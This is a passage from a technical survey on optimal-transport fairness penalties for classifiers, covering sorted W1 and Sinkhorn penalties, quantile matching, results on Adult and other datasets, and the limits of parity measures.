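| 1/3 to 1/2 | 1/6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.083 |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.017 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.100 |

The total is 0.267. B leads or is level at every cut-off, so this equals the difference between the group means.

Rounding up is fragile in floating-point arithmetic. In 64-bit numbers, 25 × (7/25) comes out slightly above 7, so a program rounds it up to 8 and reads the wrong score. Multiplying every mark by nm turns the marks into whole numbers and avoids the problem:

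```
input: scores s (n of them) and t (m of them), power q
s = sort(s);  t = sort(t)                     # ranks start at 1
H = sort of the integers k·m (k = 1…n) and l·n (l = 1…m)
total = 0;  last = 0
for h in H:
    total = total + |s[ceil(h/m)] − t[ceil(h/n)]|^q · (h − last)/(n·m)
    last = h
return total
```

Here `ceil` should be an integer division that rounds up. The result also depends on which end of each interval the program uses. The printed formula in Medina-Olivares and colleagues' credit model takes the quantiles at the lower end, hᵢ₋₁. In the four-person example, this compares 0.2 with 0.4 twice, never reaches the upper scores, and gives 0.20 instead of 0.25.

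Few papers report running times for sorted penalties. Jiang and colleagues measured about 0.02 seconds per gradient step on datasets of up to 32,950 training records. These datasets included Adult, on which the full-data Sinkhorn baseline of Rychener and colleagues ran out of memory. The two teams used different code and machines, so the comparison is rough.

### What smoothing adds on a line

The remaining argument for using Sinkhorn on scores is that the gradient of S_ε shrinks near parity, which reduces oscillation and may remove some false minima. But penalties computed by sorting can also be smooth.

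The large-ε limit of S_ε is half the energy distance, which is the integral of (F_A − F_B)². It can be computed by sorting both groups' scores together, multiplying the squared difference between the cumulative shares at each score by the distance to the next score, and summing the results. In the running example this gives 0.25 · 0.2 + 0 · 0.2 + 0.25 · 0.3 = 0.125, as before. The unbiased version also needs the average distances within each group, which sorting provides because the sum of |sᵢ − sⱼ| over all pairs of n people is Σₖ (2k − n − 1)·s₍ₖ₎. Sorting computes both limits of S_ε exactly, so Sinkhorn iterations are needed only for values of ε in between.

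A sorted penalty can imitate even those intermediate values. The sorted matching is the cheapest one for every convex function of the distance, because the crossing argument for |s − t| uses only convexity. One such function is the Huber cost, which is quadratic for small distances and linear for large ones:

c(d) = d²/(4ε) if |d| ≤ 2ε, and |d| − ε otherwise

For densely packed scores, S_ε is also close to h²/(4ε) when the difference h between the groups is small. With h = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, S_ε is about 0.011 and the Huber cost is 0.0125. With ε = 0.01, they are 0.030 and 0.040. Despite these differences, the Huber cost shares the main property of S_ε, a gradient that shrinks near parity, and it needs no iterations, stopping rule or self terms. The fairness experiments below use plain or squared distances, so the Huber cost still needs testing.

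### Exact W1 penalties and the majority-class check

Jiang and colleagues trained logistic regressions with exact transport plans computed by sorting. They used entropic iterations only to compute the common target, the barycentre, on a grid of 50 or 90 bins with up to 1,000 iterations. They measured disparity as W1 summed over pairs of groups. On Adult, with four groups by race and sex, the penalty cut disparity from 0.806 to 0.044, or from an average of about 0.13 to 0.007 per pair. The error at a cut-off of 0.5 rose from 14.2% to 19.9%.

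For comparison, the last column gives the error rate of always predicting the more common outcome, calculated from the class shares in each full dataset.

| Dataset | No penalty | W1 penalty | W1 penalty, group not an input | Always the majority class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 14.2% | 19.9% | 23.0% | about 24% |
| German Credit | 24.8% | 30.6% | 30.6% | 30% |
| Bank Marketing | 9.4% | 11.4% | 11.4% | 11.3% |
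| Communities and Crime | 11.6% | 31.3% | 31.3% | 30% |

On three of the four datasets, the penalised models did no better than the trivial rule, and the small differences could come from the random choice of test set. On German Credit, both penalised models and a constrained baseline misclassified 101 of the 330 test applicants (30.6%) and had a threshold gap of zero at 0.5. All three models probably put every applicant on the same side of that cut-off, in which case acceptance rates were equal only because the models did not distinguish between applicants there.

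The selection rule explains much of this. Jiang and colleagues reported the setting with the lowest disparity, and half of the settings in their sweep had α = 0, which switches off the prediction loss. Their tables therefore show the extreme end of the trade-off. Jiang and colleagues also don't report how well the scores still ranked people, and a model can rank people well even when all its scores are below 0.5. On Adult, the model with the group as an input kept about 40% of the unpenalised model's gain over the trivial rule, and the model without it kept about 10%. Lohaus and colleagues discarded models that kept less than a quarter of this gain, so they would have discarded the second model.

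The same penalty looked better in *Optimal Transport of Classifiers to Fairness*. Buyl and De Bie varied the penalty's weight on the Adult and Bank Marketing datasets and measured AUC, the probability that a random person with a positive outcome scores higher than a random person with a negative one. Its trade-off between AUC and demographic parity was similar to that of the two other penalties they tested. So the penalty does not always cause a collapse, but a selection rule that ignores accuracy can lead to one.

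Medina-Olivares and colleagues also sort the scores, noting that entropic regularisation is unnecessary when scores are one-dimensional. Their model, findr, adds a neural network to a logistic regression and keeps the network's contribution uncorrelated with the regression's inputs, so the regression coefficients stay interpretable. In a simulation where the true relationship was linear, the regression part still accounted for 98% of the variation in the logits at λ = 1, so the W1 penalty did not move the model's adjustments into the network. When the simulated relationship was non-linear, the regression part's share was between 44% and 56% for every λ reported.

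### Squared distances on images and biographies

Sorting also works for larger networks. Risser, Vincenot and Loubes (2019), in *Tackling Algorithmic Bias in Neural-Network Classifiers Using Wasserstein-2 Regularization*, penalise the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between the groups' score distributions.

1. It computes the cumulative distribution of scores in each group on a grid, from the whole training set or a large random sample.
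2. For each person in the batch, it finds the share of the person's own group with lower scores.
3. It looks up the score at that same share in the other group.
4. It pushes the person's score towards this counterpart, with a force that grows with the distance between them.

The comparison covers many more people than the batch, which lowers the sampling floor, but backpropagation covers only the batch. A variant compares the distributions of squared errors instead of scores, to equalise error rates.

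On Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute, the penalty raised the ratio of the two groups' positive rates from 0.37 to 0.68, while accuracy fell from 82% to 78%, only slightly above the 76% from always predicting a low income. But the penalised network identified 85% of high-earning men and 83% of high-earning women, against 73% and 64% without the penalty. False positive rates also rose, from 20% to 25% for men and from 5% to 20% for women. Accuracy alone can therefore understate a model's usefulness when one outcome is rare, so a comparison with the majority-class rate should include the true positive rates. A logistic regression with a W1 penalty reached a ratio of 0.94 but only 65% accuracy, which is worse than always predicting a low income.

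Two image experiments show how much the cause of the gap matters. In the first, the network had to separate the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Risser and colleagues turned half of the images upside down to create a second group, and mislabelled 65% of that group's sevens in the training data. Without a penalty, the network classified 92% of test images correctly in the mislabelled group and 96% in the other. With a suitable λ, these figures were 93% and 95%, and the ratio of positive rates rose from 0.86 to 0.96. The penalty barely changed accuracy here because the gap came only from faulty training labels, and the test labels were correct.

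The second task was to predict whether annotators had called a celebrity "attractive" in CelebA photographs, with "young" as the sensitive attribute. Raising the ratio of positive rates to about 0.6 reduced accuracy only a little, but raising it above 0.8 reduced accuracy a lot. Beyond a certain λ, training became unstable, and similar values of λ could give a moderate result, a fair but inaccurate model, or a model that was both unfair and inaccurate. This resembles the jump between neighbouring penalty weights that Ramirez and colleagues describe for non-convex trade-offs.

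Jourdan, Kaninku and colleagues (2023), in *How Optimal Transport Can Tackle Gender Biases in Multi-Class Neural-Network Classifiers*, extend the method to language. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer, on about 400,000 online biographies to predict which of 28 occupations each person had. The model outputs 28 probabilities per person, so a natural penalty would use a Sinkhorn divergence to compare the groups' distributions of these vectors. They rejected this because the number of people needed for a reasonable comparison grows rapidly with the number of outputs. The sampling error of a Sinkhorn divergence falls like 1/√n in any dimension, which weakens their objection in principle. But in 28 dimensions the constant in the bound of Genevay and colleagues contains 1/ε¹⁴, so the bound is little help here.

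Their alternative is to penalise one class at a time. They first trained the network without a penalty and looked for occupations where the true positive rates of men and women differed by more than 10 percentage points. Among occupations with enough data, these were surgeon, where the rate was higher for men, and model, where it was higher for women. For each, they compared the probabilities the network gave that occupation for men and for women who worked in it. This treats the outputs as unrelated, as a naive Bayes classifier does.

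Over five runs, the penalty nearly halved the gap for models and also reduced the gap for surgeons. A common alternative, replacing gendered pronouns and first names in the text, had little effect on the gap for models and reduced the gap for surgeons by less. The penalised network was slightly less accurate than the unpenalised one but more accurate than the one trained on neutralised text. Jourdan and colleagues left out disc jockeys, dietitians and paralegals, which also had large gaps, because each had fewer than 100 biographies from one of the sexes. They expected the network to memorise those people instead of learning something general.

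Each penalised run took about 70 hours, against 36 without the penalty. For each regularised class present in a batch, the network had to process the biographies of 16 extra men and 16 extra women. This probably accounts for the extra hours, since comparing scores from a few dozen people takes negligible time. Replacing sorting with Sinkhorn would barely have changed the running time, because in a large model the number of forward passes matters more than the choice of transport solver.

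### Matching quantiles after training

A developer who may use the group label when making decisions can skip the penalty and adjust the scores after training. Jiang and colleagues divide each group's scores into 100 quantile bins and replace the scores in each bin with the value of the same bin in a common target distribution. In the running example, the groups' lower scores, 0.2 and 0.4, could both become 0.3, and their upper scores, 0.6 and 0.9, could both become 0.75. W1 is then zero, and people in each group keep their order.

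Matching to the W1 barycentre provably changes the fewest decisions, averaged over uniformly drawn cut-offs. This follows from the link between transport cost and changed decisions, because the barycentre minimises the groups' total distance to the target, weighted by group size. In the example, scores move by 0.125 on average, half the W1 distance between the groups. By the triangle inequality, no common target gives a smaller average when the groups are equally large.

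In their experiments, this adjustment often matched or beat the penalty. The table gives the error at a cut-off of 0.5, then the disparity summed over pairs of groups.

| Dataset | No adjustment | W1 penalty | Quantiles matched to barycentre | Quantiles matched to all scores pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 14.2%, 0.806 | 19.9%, 0.044 | 17.4%, 0.042 | 16.5%, 0.059 |
| German Credit | 24.8%, 0.103 | 30.6%, 0.003 | 25.8%, 0.023 | 24.8%, 0.025 |
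| Bank Marketing | 9.4%, 0.610 | 11.4%, 0.050 | 10.0%, 0.062 | 9.7%, 0.063 |
| Communities and Crime | 11.6%, 7.649 | 31.3%, 0.039 | 32.1%, 0.680 | 32.1%, 0.822 |

On Adult, matching to the barycentre gave a lower error than the penalty at the same disparity. On German Credit, matching to the pooled scores cut disparity by three quarters with no increase in error. Communities and Crime is the exception. It has eight groups defined by racial make-up and only 499 communities in the test set, so quantiles estimated in training probably fitted the test groups poorly.

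Equalising groups' positive rates at one cut-off can increase disparity at others. Jiang and colleagues also tested a method in the style of Hardt and colleagues, which shifts each group's scores to equalise positive rates at 0.5. On Bank Marketing, it reduced the gap at 0.5 from 0.135 to 0.018 but raised disparity across all cut-offs from 0.61 to 1.057.

Quantile matching takes seconds, works on any model, and lets a developer change the degree of adjustment without retraining. Its main limitation is that it needs each person's group at decision time. Two people with the same features can receive different scores because of their group, which may be unlawful in settings such as hiring or lending. It also relies on stable score distributions, so the developer must re-estimate the quantiles when the population changes. A network trained with a penalty does not need the group label at decision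 time, though it can infer the group from other features.

### Hidden layers and other vectors

Vectors have no natural order, so sorting does not solve their transport problem, but Sinkhorn can still be used on them. Oneto and colleagues apply it to a hidden layer that several prediction tasks share. Parity in that layer carries over to every output built on it, including one that a developer trains later for a new task.

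Their network has one hidden layer and a separate linear output for each task. The loss adds the prediction errors of all tasks to the distance between the two groups' hidden vectors in each task. They compared three distances: the gap between mean vectors, MMD with a Gaussian kernel, and a Sinkhorn divergence with squared distances. Sex was the sensitive attribute in all three datasets:

- School, with exam results of 15,362 pupils in 139 London schools, where each school is a task
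- University of Genoa, with 5,000 student records and ten exams to predict
- MovieLens, with 100,000 film ratings by 943 users, where the tasks are to predict users' preferences.

To test transfer, they trained on all tasks but one, froze the hidden layer, fitted a new output on 70% of the remaining task's data and tested it on the other 30%. They repeated this 30 times. The parity gap is the difference between the groups in how often each output value occurs, averaged over output values. Each cell below gives the error and the parity gap for a network that has a sigmoid hidden layer and does not receive the person's sex.

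| Method | School | Genoa | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 7.7%, 0.088 | 9.1%, 0.175 | 7.9%, 0.128 |
| Constraint on each task's output | 13.5%, 0.026 | 12.1%, 0.142 | 10.8%, 0.012 |
| Adversarial method of 2018 | 12.9%, 0.023 | 12.9%, 0.160 | 11.4%, 0.018 |
| Adversarial method of 2016 | 13.4%, 0.032 | 11.0%, 0.101 | 11.5%, 0.022 |
| Mean gap | 9.9%, 0.018 | 11.7%, 0.136 | 10.3%, 0.012 |
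| MMD | 10.1%, 0.017 | 11.9%, 0.126 | 10.1%, 0.009 |
| Sinkhorn divergence | 10.2%, 0.017 | 11.6%, 0.115 | 9.8%, 0.008 |

The three distances performed similarly. On the School dataset, the Sinkhorn penalty cut the parity gap from 0.088 to 0.017 and raised the error from 7.7% to 10.2%, while MMD reached the same gap with an error of 10.1%. Across all 24 combinations of dataset, hidden layer, task type and input that Oneto and colleagues report, the Sinkhorn penalty left a smaller parity gap than MMD in 15, a larger gap in six and the same gap in three. Most of these differences are small. Sinkhorn's largest advantages were on the Genoa data when the network had the person's sex as an input. On new tasks, for example, it left a gap of 0.135, against 0.162 for MMD.

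An adversarial method trains a second network to predict the group from the hidden layer, while the main network learns to make this prediction fail. It needs no distance, kernel or ε, but training two networks against each other is harder than training one. In these experiments the distances usually did better, except on the Genoa data, where the 2016 method had the lowest error and the smallest gap of any fairness method.

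The choice of hyperparameters also affects the comparison. Oneto and colleagues shortlisted settings with an error close to the best and then took the fairest, which is a sounder rule than minimising disparity alone. But they compared only networks with one hidden layer, and they measured parity on the final outputs rather than W1.

Their theory covers only MMD. It bounds the average MMD between the groups on a new random task by the average on the training tasks, plus a term of order √(r/T), where r is the number of hidden units and T the number of training tasks. The bound is useful when there are many more tasks than hidden units. School, with 139 schools, might meet this condition, but the ten exams at Genoa would not with a hidden layer of normal size. Extending the bound to the Sinkhorn divergence would require its sampling bias and a limit on how fast its sample value changes with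 the hidden vectors, neither of which they had derived.

Sliced transport takes less computation than Sinkhorn for vectors. The program draws a random direction, projects every hidden vector onto it, and sorts the results as it would scores. It then averages the transport cost over many directions, so each step needs one sort per group for each direction. Le proves that, for squared distances and smooth models, the subgradients of this average converge to their population values as the number of people, and then the number of directions, grows. The paper gives no comparable guarantee for the Sinkhorn divergence on vectors, but the Sinkhorn plan matches whole vectors, while each slice compares them along only one direction.

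### Transport between similar people

Buyl and De Bie instead use entropic transport to move scores between people. They treat each person's score as mass located at that person. The cost of moving mass from one person to another is the distance between their features, excluding the protected attributes. The penalty is the smallest cost of moving the scores until they satisfy a chosen fairness condition, such as equal mean scores in all groups.

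In the running example, the total score is 0.8 in group A and 1.3 in group B. Equal means require a total of 1.05 in each group, so 0.25 has to move from B to A. The transport cost is lowest when this amount moves between the most similar pair of people from the two groups, and it equals 0.25 times the distance between their features. The penalty is therefore small when similar people in different groups can exchange scores, and large when the groups have little in common.

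Sorting cannot solve this problem because the distances are between features. Without an entropy term, the solution comes from a linear programme and is not differentiable in the scores. Buyl and De Bie therefore add entropy with ε = 0.001 and use updates like Sinkhorn's. They compute one multiplier per person from a formula, and find the others, only one per fairness condition, numerically. They also subtract a correction, similar in purpose to the self terms of S_ε, so that the penalty is zero for a model that already satisfies the condition.

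The paper tests logistic regressions on four datasets, with ten random splits each. For demographic parity, the new penalty performed similarly to the W1 penalty and to a simple penalty on mean gaps. For equalised odds, it gave a clearly better trade-off than the mean-gap penalty on Adult and on a diabetes dataset, but no real advantage on Dutch census data. The paper suggests that conditioning on the outcome helps because people with the same outcome tend to have similar features. The method also handles several sensitive attributes at once and continuous ones such as age, whereas the W1 penalty requires dividing people into groups.

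However, the fairness conditions concern averages, and Buyl and De Bie measured fairness as the correlation between the score and the attribute. Their experiments therefore do not measure the differences in shape that W1 is designed to reduce.

### Kernel and mean-gap penalties

The simplest alternative penalises the gap between mean scores, which needs only two averages, but it can miss differences between groups whose cumulative curves cross. Kernel penalties such as MMD can detect these differences, but they depend on the kernel width. Suppose each group has one person, and their scores are a distance d apart. With a Gaussian kernel of width σ, the squared MMD is 2 − 2·exp(−d²/(2σ²)). At σ = 0.1, its gradient with respect to d is about 12 when d = 0.1 but only 0.0004 when d = 0.5. MMD therefore barely pushes together groups that are far apart relative to σ, while the W1 gradient is 1 at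 any distance. The energy distance avoids this problem because its kernel has no width parameter.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness via Independence*, compare five penalties. Three are the mean gap, MMD and a mutual-information penalty called the prejudice remover. A fourth, HSIC, is a kernel measure of the dependence between prediction and group. The fifth is their own, the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence:

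log(mean kernel within A) + log(mean kernel within B) − 2·log(mean kernel between A and B)

The squared MMD combines the same three averages without the logarithms. The table shows their results on Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute, averaged over ten splits. The gaps are in percentage points.

| Penalty | Accuracy | Gap in positive predictions | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
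| None | 85.6% | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| Mean gap | 82.4% | 1.3 | 20.2 |
| MMD | 81.9% | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| HSIC | 82.9% | 2.7 | 18.5 |
| Prejudice remover | 81.8% | 0.7 | 12.5 |
| Cauchy–Schwarz | 83.3% | 2.4 | 2.3 |

All five penalties reduced the gap in positive predictions. Four of them widened the gap in true positive rates, which often happens when demographic parity is enforced and base rates differ. The Cauchy–Schwarz penalty reduced both gaps. But when base rates differ, groups with equal shares of positive predictions and equal true positive rates must have different false positive rates, unless the classifier does no better than chance. The remaining difference has probably moved into the false positives, which the table does not include. This result can still suit an organisation that cares mainly about people with Y = 1.

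Liu and colleagues attribute the advantage to a theorem that, for normal distributions, the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence is never larger than the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This explanation is weak because a smaller penalty value is little evidence of fairness on new data, and λ rescales the value anyway. A simpler explanation is the logarithm in the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence. With one person in each group, the divergence is d²/σ², so its gradient grows with the distance d, whereas the gradient of MMD vanishes at large distances. The divergence therefore behaves like a squared transport cost when the groups are far apart.

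### How much evidence bears on Sinkhorn itself

There is little direct evidence for a Sinkhorn penalty on scores. Oneto and colleagues apply the Sinkhorn divergence to hidden layers. Jiang and colleagues and Medina-Olivares and colleagues compare scores by sorting, and the methods for images and biographies match ranks on a grid. Neither the main comparison by Liu and colleagues nor the FFB benchmark includes a transport penalty. The closest test is the full-data Sinkhorn baseline of Rychener and colleagues, which achieved almost the same trade-offs as the energy distance but ran far more slowly.

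None of these experiments compares training the same network with sorted W1 and with S_ε on its scores. The reasons to prefer sorting for scores are therefore its exactness and speed, not a measured difference in fairness or accuracy. In the experiments of Oneto and colleagues, results differed little between MMD, Sinkhorn and mean-gap penalties, which suggests that λ, the batch size and the model selection rule often matter more than the distance.

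| Case | Suitable method | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| One score, and the group label is lawful and known at decision time | Quantile matching after training | Needs stable score distributions and enough people per group |
| One score, label known only in training, large groups | Sorted W1 penalty | Gradient keeps full strength near parity |
| The same, where training oscillates near parity | Sorted squared or Huber cost | Leaves small gaps open |
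| One score, small batches | Unbiased energy distance | Targets the average squared gap |
| Hidden layer shared by several tasks | Sinkhorn divergence or MMD | Needs a choice of ε or kernel width |
| Long hidden vectors and large batches | Sliced transport | Needs many random directions |
| Many output classes | Sorted distance for each class with a large gap | Ignores relations between classes |
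| Continuous attribute, or equalised odds with feature similarity | Entropic transport between people | Controls averages only |
| First baseline | Mean gap | Misses differences in shape |

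## What a small penalty does not guarantee, and how to check

A W1 of 0.02 after training means the threshold gap, averaged over all cut-offs, is 2 percentage points. Most organisations apply one cut-off, and the gap at that cut-off can be anything from 0 to 100 points.

### Average and worst-case gaps

Suppose everyone in group A scores 0.49 and everyone in group B scores 0.51. W1 is 0.02, but at a cut-off of 0.5 all of group B passes and nobody in group A does. W1 is small because it averages the gap in pass rates over all cut-offs, and that gap is 100 percentage points for cut-offs between the two scores and zero for the rest. Limiting the largest score difference at any rank, one of the options that Wang and colleagues study, would not help, because that difference is also 0.02.

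When scores are more spread out, W1 does limit the largest gap. Gaunt and Li (2022), in *Bounding Kolmogorov distances through Wasserstein and related integral probability metrics*, quote this bound from earlier work:

largest gap ≤ √(2 · M · W1)

Here M is the highest density of scores in one of the groups. M is 1 if that group's scores are spread evenly over [0, 1], and 10 if they are spread evenly over a tenth of that range.

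To see why the bound holds, suppose A's cumulative curve is above B's by D at some cut-off, and let M be B's highest density. To the right of the cut-off, A's curve cannot fall and B's rises by at most M per unit of score, so the gap cannot close in less than a distance of D/M. The area between the curves over that distance is at least that of a triangle with base D/M and height D. W1 is the whole area between the curves, so W1 ≥ D²/(2M). If B's curve is higher, the same argument works to the left of the cut-off.

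Some distributions reach the bound exactly. For example, suppose group B's scores are spread evenly over [0, 1], and group A's scores are the same except that everyone who would have scored between 0.5 and 0.7 scores 0.5. Then W1 is 0.02 and the gap at 0.5 is 20 percentage points, which equals the bound for M = 1.

The bound is too weak to guarantee much. To guarantee a largest gap of 5 points when scores are evenly spread, W1 would have to be at most 0.00125, which is below the sampling floor unless each group has about 125,000 people. If scores are bunched so that M = 10, W1 would have to be at most 0.000125. Bunching is normal when the outcome is rare, as in fraud detection, because almost everyone scores near zero. If the density near zero grows like 1/√s, Gaunt and Li's version of the bound shrinks only with the cube root of W1.

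Measuring the largest gap directly is much easier. If the two distributions are identical and each group has 5,000 people, the measured gap stays below 2.7 percentage points in 95% of samples.

*Distributionally Fair Stochastic Optimization using Wasserstein Distance* (2024) proves bounds between W1 and the largest gap and concludes that the two measures are "rather similar". For scores in [0, 1], W1 cannot exceed the largest gap, because W1 is the average gap over all thresholds. Any bound in the other direction must depend on how the scores are spaced, because the two groups at 0.49 and 0.51 could be closer together and the largest gap would still be 100 points.

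The largest gap can also exaggerate the difference between groups. *On the Maximal Local Disparity of Fairness-Aware Classifiers* (2024) describes a model for the Bank dataset whose largest gap was 0.118 because many predictions were around 0.02. It proposes replacing the gap at each cut-off with the smallest gap within a chosen distance of that cut-off, then taking the maximum. With a distance of 0.01, the groups at 0.49 and 0.51 get a value of zero. This is reasonable if the lender would be equally happy with a cut-off of 0.52, but not if the cut-off is fixed at 0.5.

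Rychener and colleagues offer a way to choose between the measures, based on how much people value their scores. W1 is at most δ exactly when the groups' expected utilities differ by at most δ for every utility function with a slope of at most 1. The largest gap limits the difference in the same way for utilities that jump from 0 to 1 at a cut-off. W1 therefore suits a score that sets a salary or an interest rate, where a difference of 0.02 has a small effect, and the largest gap suits a score that decides who gets a loan.

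*Fairness-aware Classification* (2018) gives another example of a misleading penalty on averages. In its dataset, a penalty linear in people's distance from the decision boundary is zero, but the real gap in decisions is 25 points. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) traces such errors to people far from the boundary, whose large values are hard to bound.

### Lowering the penalty by squeezing the scores

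Halving every score in the running example lowers W1 from 0.25 to 0.125 and keeps the four people in the same order. If the lender also halves the cut-off, its decisions stay the same, so the penalty can fall without any change in how the lender treats people. This happens even with exact W1 and unlimited data, so it is separate from the squeezing of scores that entropic bias and small batches cause.

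The prediction loss discourages a model from compressing its scores to lower the penalty, but does not prevent it. Suppose a model with calibrated scores shrinks them all towards their mean by a fraction k. The squared error rises by k²V, where V is the variance of the scores, while the penalty term falls by λ·k·W1. For small k the penalty term falls by more than the squared error rises, so some shrinkage always lowers the total loss. The total loss is lowest when k is λ·W1/(2V), up to a maximum of 1. With a standard deviation of 0.2, a W1 of 0.1 and λ = 0.2, this means shrinking every score by a quarter, which lowers W1 to 0.075 and raises the squared error by only 0.0025.

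This calculation assumes that the model has no better way to close the gap. A model that receives the group as an input has one, because it can shift each group's scores directly. For a model without that input, compression may be the best option left.

Someone could also compress scores on purpose. Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann (2023), in *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores*, warn that an organisation could mask a disparity without helping the disadvantaged group by stretching the part of the scale where gaps between groups are small and shrinking the part where they are large.

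Their alternative averages the gap over cut-offs placed at each person's score, instead of over evenly spaced ones. Without ties, this equals W1 computed on each score's rank in the whole population, so no increasing transformation of the scores can change it. In the running example this rank-based gap is 0.25, and it stays the same if every score is halved or squared. For two groups of equal size, one with every score at 0.49 and the other with every score at 0.51, it is 0.5, the value for complete separation.

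How cut-offs are weighted can change whether the gap in true positive rates or false positive rates looks larger. For a logistic regression on Adult, Becker and colleagues found average gaps between women and men of 0.161 in true positive rates and 0.118 in false positive rates when they weighted cut-offs evenly. When they weighted cut-offs by the distribution of people's scores, the gaps were 0.107 and 0.164.

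*Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020) argues instead that a fairness distance should change when the scores are transformed. This is right when the score itself is the consequence, as in risk-based pricing, because compressing prices does bring them closer together. When the score only ranks people or is compared with a cut-off that can be moved, the rank-based version is better. Dividing W1 by the standard deviation of all scores is a cruder check because it corrects only for linear rescaling.

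### When equal distributions are the wrong target

Even a W1 of exactly zero can hide unequal treatment. Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues, in *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024), give a hypothetical example of loan approvals:

| Income | Men approved | Women approved | Share of men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Medium | 60% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
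| Low | 40% | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

In this example, women's approval rate is 20 points lower than men's at every income level, but the overall rates are equal because the women have higher incomes. Conditional demographic parity instead requires equal score distributions within each level of a legitimate feature, here income.

Ghassemi and colleagues turn this into two training penalties. FairLeap computes a Sinkhorn divergence between the groups at each level and averages the results. The average can weight levels equally, by their number of people, or by the mean of the two groups' shares, which keeps the larger group from dominating. FairBiT compares pairs of level and score, assigns a high transport cost to matches between different levels, and approximates the distance with nested Sinkhorn computations. On several real datasets, these penalties generally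 gave better trade-offs than other methods. In their experiments, methods that targeted overall parity did not reliably achieve conditional parity.

A conditional penalty requires someone to decide which features are legitimate, and income may itself reflect past discrimination. It also compares smaller groups. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women distributed as in the table, only 100 men have high incomes, and the sampling floor for evenly spread scores rises from 0.014 overall to 0.034 among high earners. Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, study the same problem for a continuous feature, a student's underlying ability, which they divide into intervals. Narrow intervals compare more similar students but contain fewer of them. With the best width, the bound on remaining unfairness shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the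 cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes about eight times as many people.

Parity can also make treatment worse for one group. In an example from Rychener and colleagues, an employer predicts candidates' skill from their university grade and age group. For candidates aged 40 or younger, skill equals the grade. For older candidates, it equals work experience, which the employer does not observe. Grades and experience are independent and uniformly distributed over [0, 1]. The most accurate model predicts the grade for each younger candidate and 0.5 for every older one, so the W1 distance between the two groups' scores is 0.25.

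The most accurate model that gives both age groups the same score distribution assigns every candidate a score of 0.5 + p·(grade − 0.5), where p is the share of younger candidates. Older candidates' scores now depend on grades that have nothing to do with their skill, so they get high salaries by chance. If the age groups are equally large, the average squared error rises from 0.083 to 0.104 for older candidates and from 0 to 0.021 for younger ones.

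This problem arises because the employer doesn't record work experience. If it did, the model could predict everyone's skill exactly, and W1 would be zero without any penalty because skill has the same distribution in both groups. A developer who finds that the penalty makes predictions much worse for one group should look for better features for that group before raising λ.

Equal score distributions also conflict with calibration when the groups' base rates differ. A score is calibrated in a group if, among members with score s, a share s have the positive outcome. The group's average score then equals its base rate, but groups with identical distributions have the same average score. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that the conflict remains even if a score of s can stand for any outcome rate, as long as it stands for the same rate in both groups.

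Approximate parity has a similar cost. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, define a group's calibration gap as the average difference, over its members, between their score and the outcome rate at that score. By the triangle inequality,

calibration gap of A + calibration gap of B ≥ |base rate of A − base rate of B| − W1

If 60% of one group and 30% of the other would repay, calibrated scores have a W1 distance of at least 0.3 between the groups. If a model lowers that distance to 0.05, the two groups' calibration gaps add up to at least 0.25.

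*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) measures this effect on the task of predicting oedema (a build-up of fluid). The calibration error for one sex was 0.010 with ordinary training and 0.069 after strong alignment of the two sexes. After strong alignment, the model also overestimated that sex's risk by about 7 points on average. Alignment within each outcome class gave better ranking and a lower calibration error for the worse-off sex, but larger gaps in positive rates.

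The conflict with calibration matters less when the recorded outcomes are wrong. In another example from Rychener and colleagues, a person's true chance of success is 70% if some feature is high and 30% if it is low, whatever their group. The records are accurate for one group, but for the other they show a 40% success rate at both feature values. The model with the fewest errors on the records predicts success only for people in the accurately recorded group whose feature value is high. It is wrong about 35% of the records and 40% of the true outcomes. The best model with parity predicts success for everyone with a high value, and is wrong about 40% of the records but only 30% of the true outcomes. Parity helps here because true success does not depend on the group. A developer who relies on this argument needs evidence of that from elsewhere, because the data cannot establish it.

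A developer can also demand less by requiring identical distributions only above a threshold, with the same share of each group above it. Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026) study this requirement in *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*. Their examples are hospitals that monitor high-risk patients and offices that allocate subsidised housing, where only the top of the ranking has consequences. For squared loss, they derive the best adjustment of a finished model. People in the lower ranks keep their scores, capped at the threshold. Everyone ranked higher gets the average of the groups' scores at their rank, weighted by group size.

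In the running example, with a threshold of 0.5 and half of each group above it, the upper scores of 0.6 and 0.9 both become 0.75, and the lower scores stay at 0.2 and 0.4. The gap is zero at every cut-off from 0.5 upwards. The average squared change is 0.011, against 0.016 for full parity. This method requires each person's group at prediction time. With a similar aim, the penalty can be applied during training to scores transformed so that differences below the threshold do not count.

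### Subgroups and unreliable group labels

A penalty that compares women with men and younger with older people can miss differences between combinations of sex and age. Suppose younger men and older women all score 0.8, younger women and older men all score 0.2, and the four groups are equally large. W1 is zero between the sexes and zero between the age bands, but it is 0.6 between younger men and younger women. This problem is called fairness gerrymandering, a name that *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, traces to Kearns and colleagues (2018). According to the survey, common methods such as reweighting and adversarial training often meet their targets for single attributes but still leave substantial gaps between combinations.

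*Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) instead requires the score to be independent of all the attributes jointly, which implies parity on each one. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) notes that the reverse does not hold, since equal rates on each attribute do not limit the gap between combinations of attributes.

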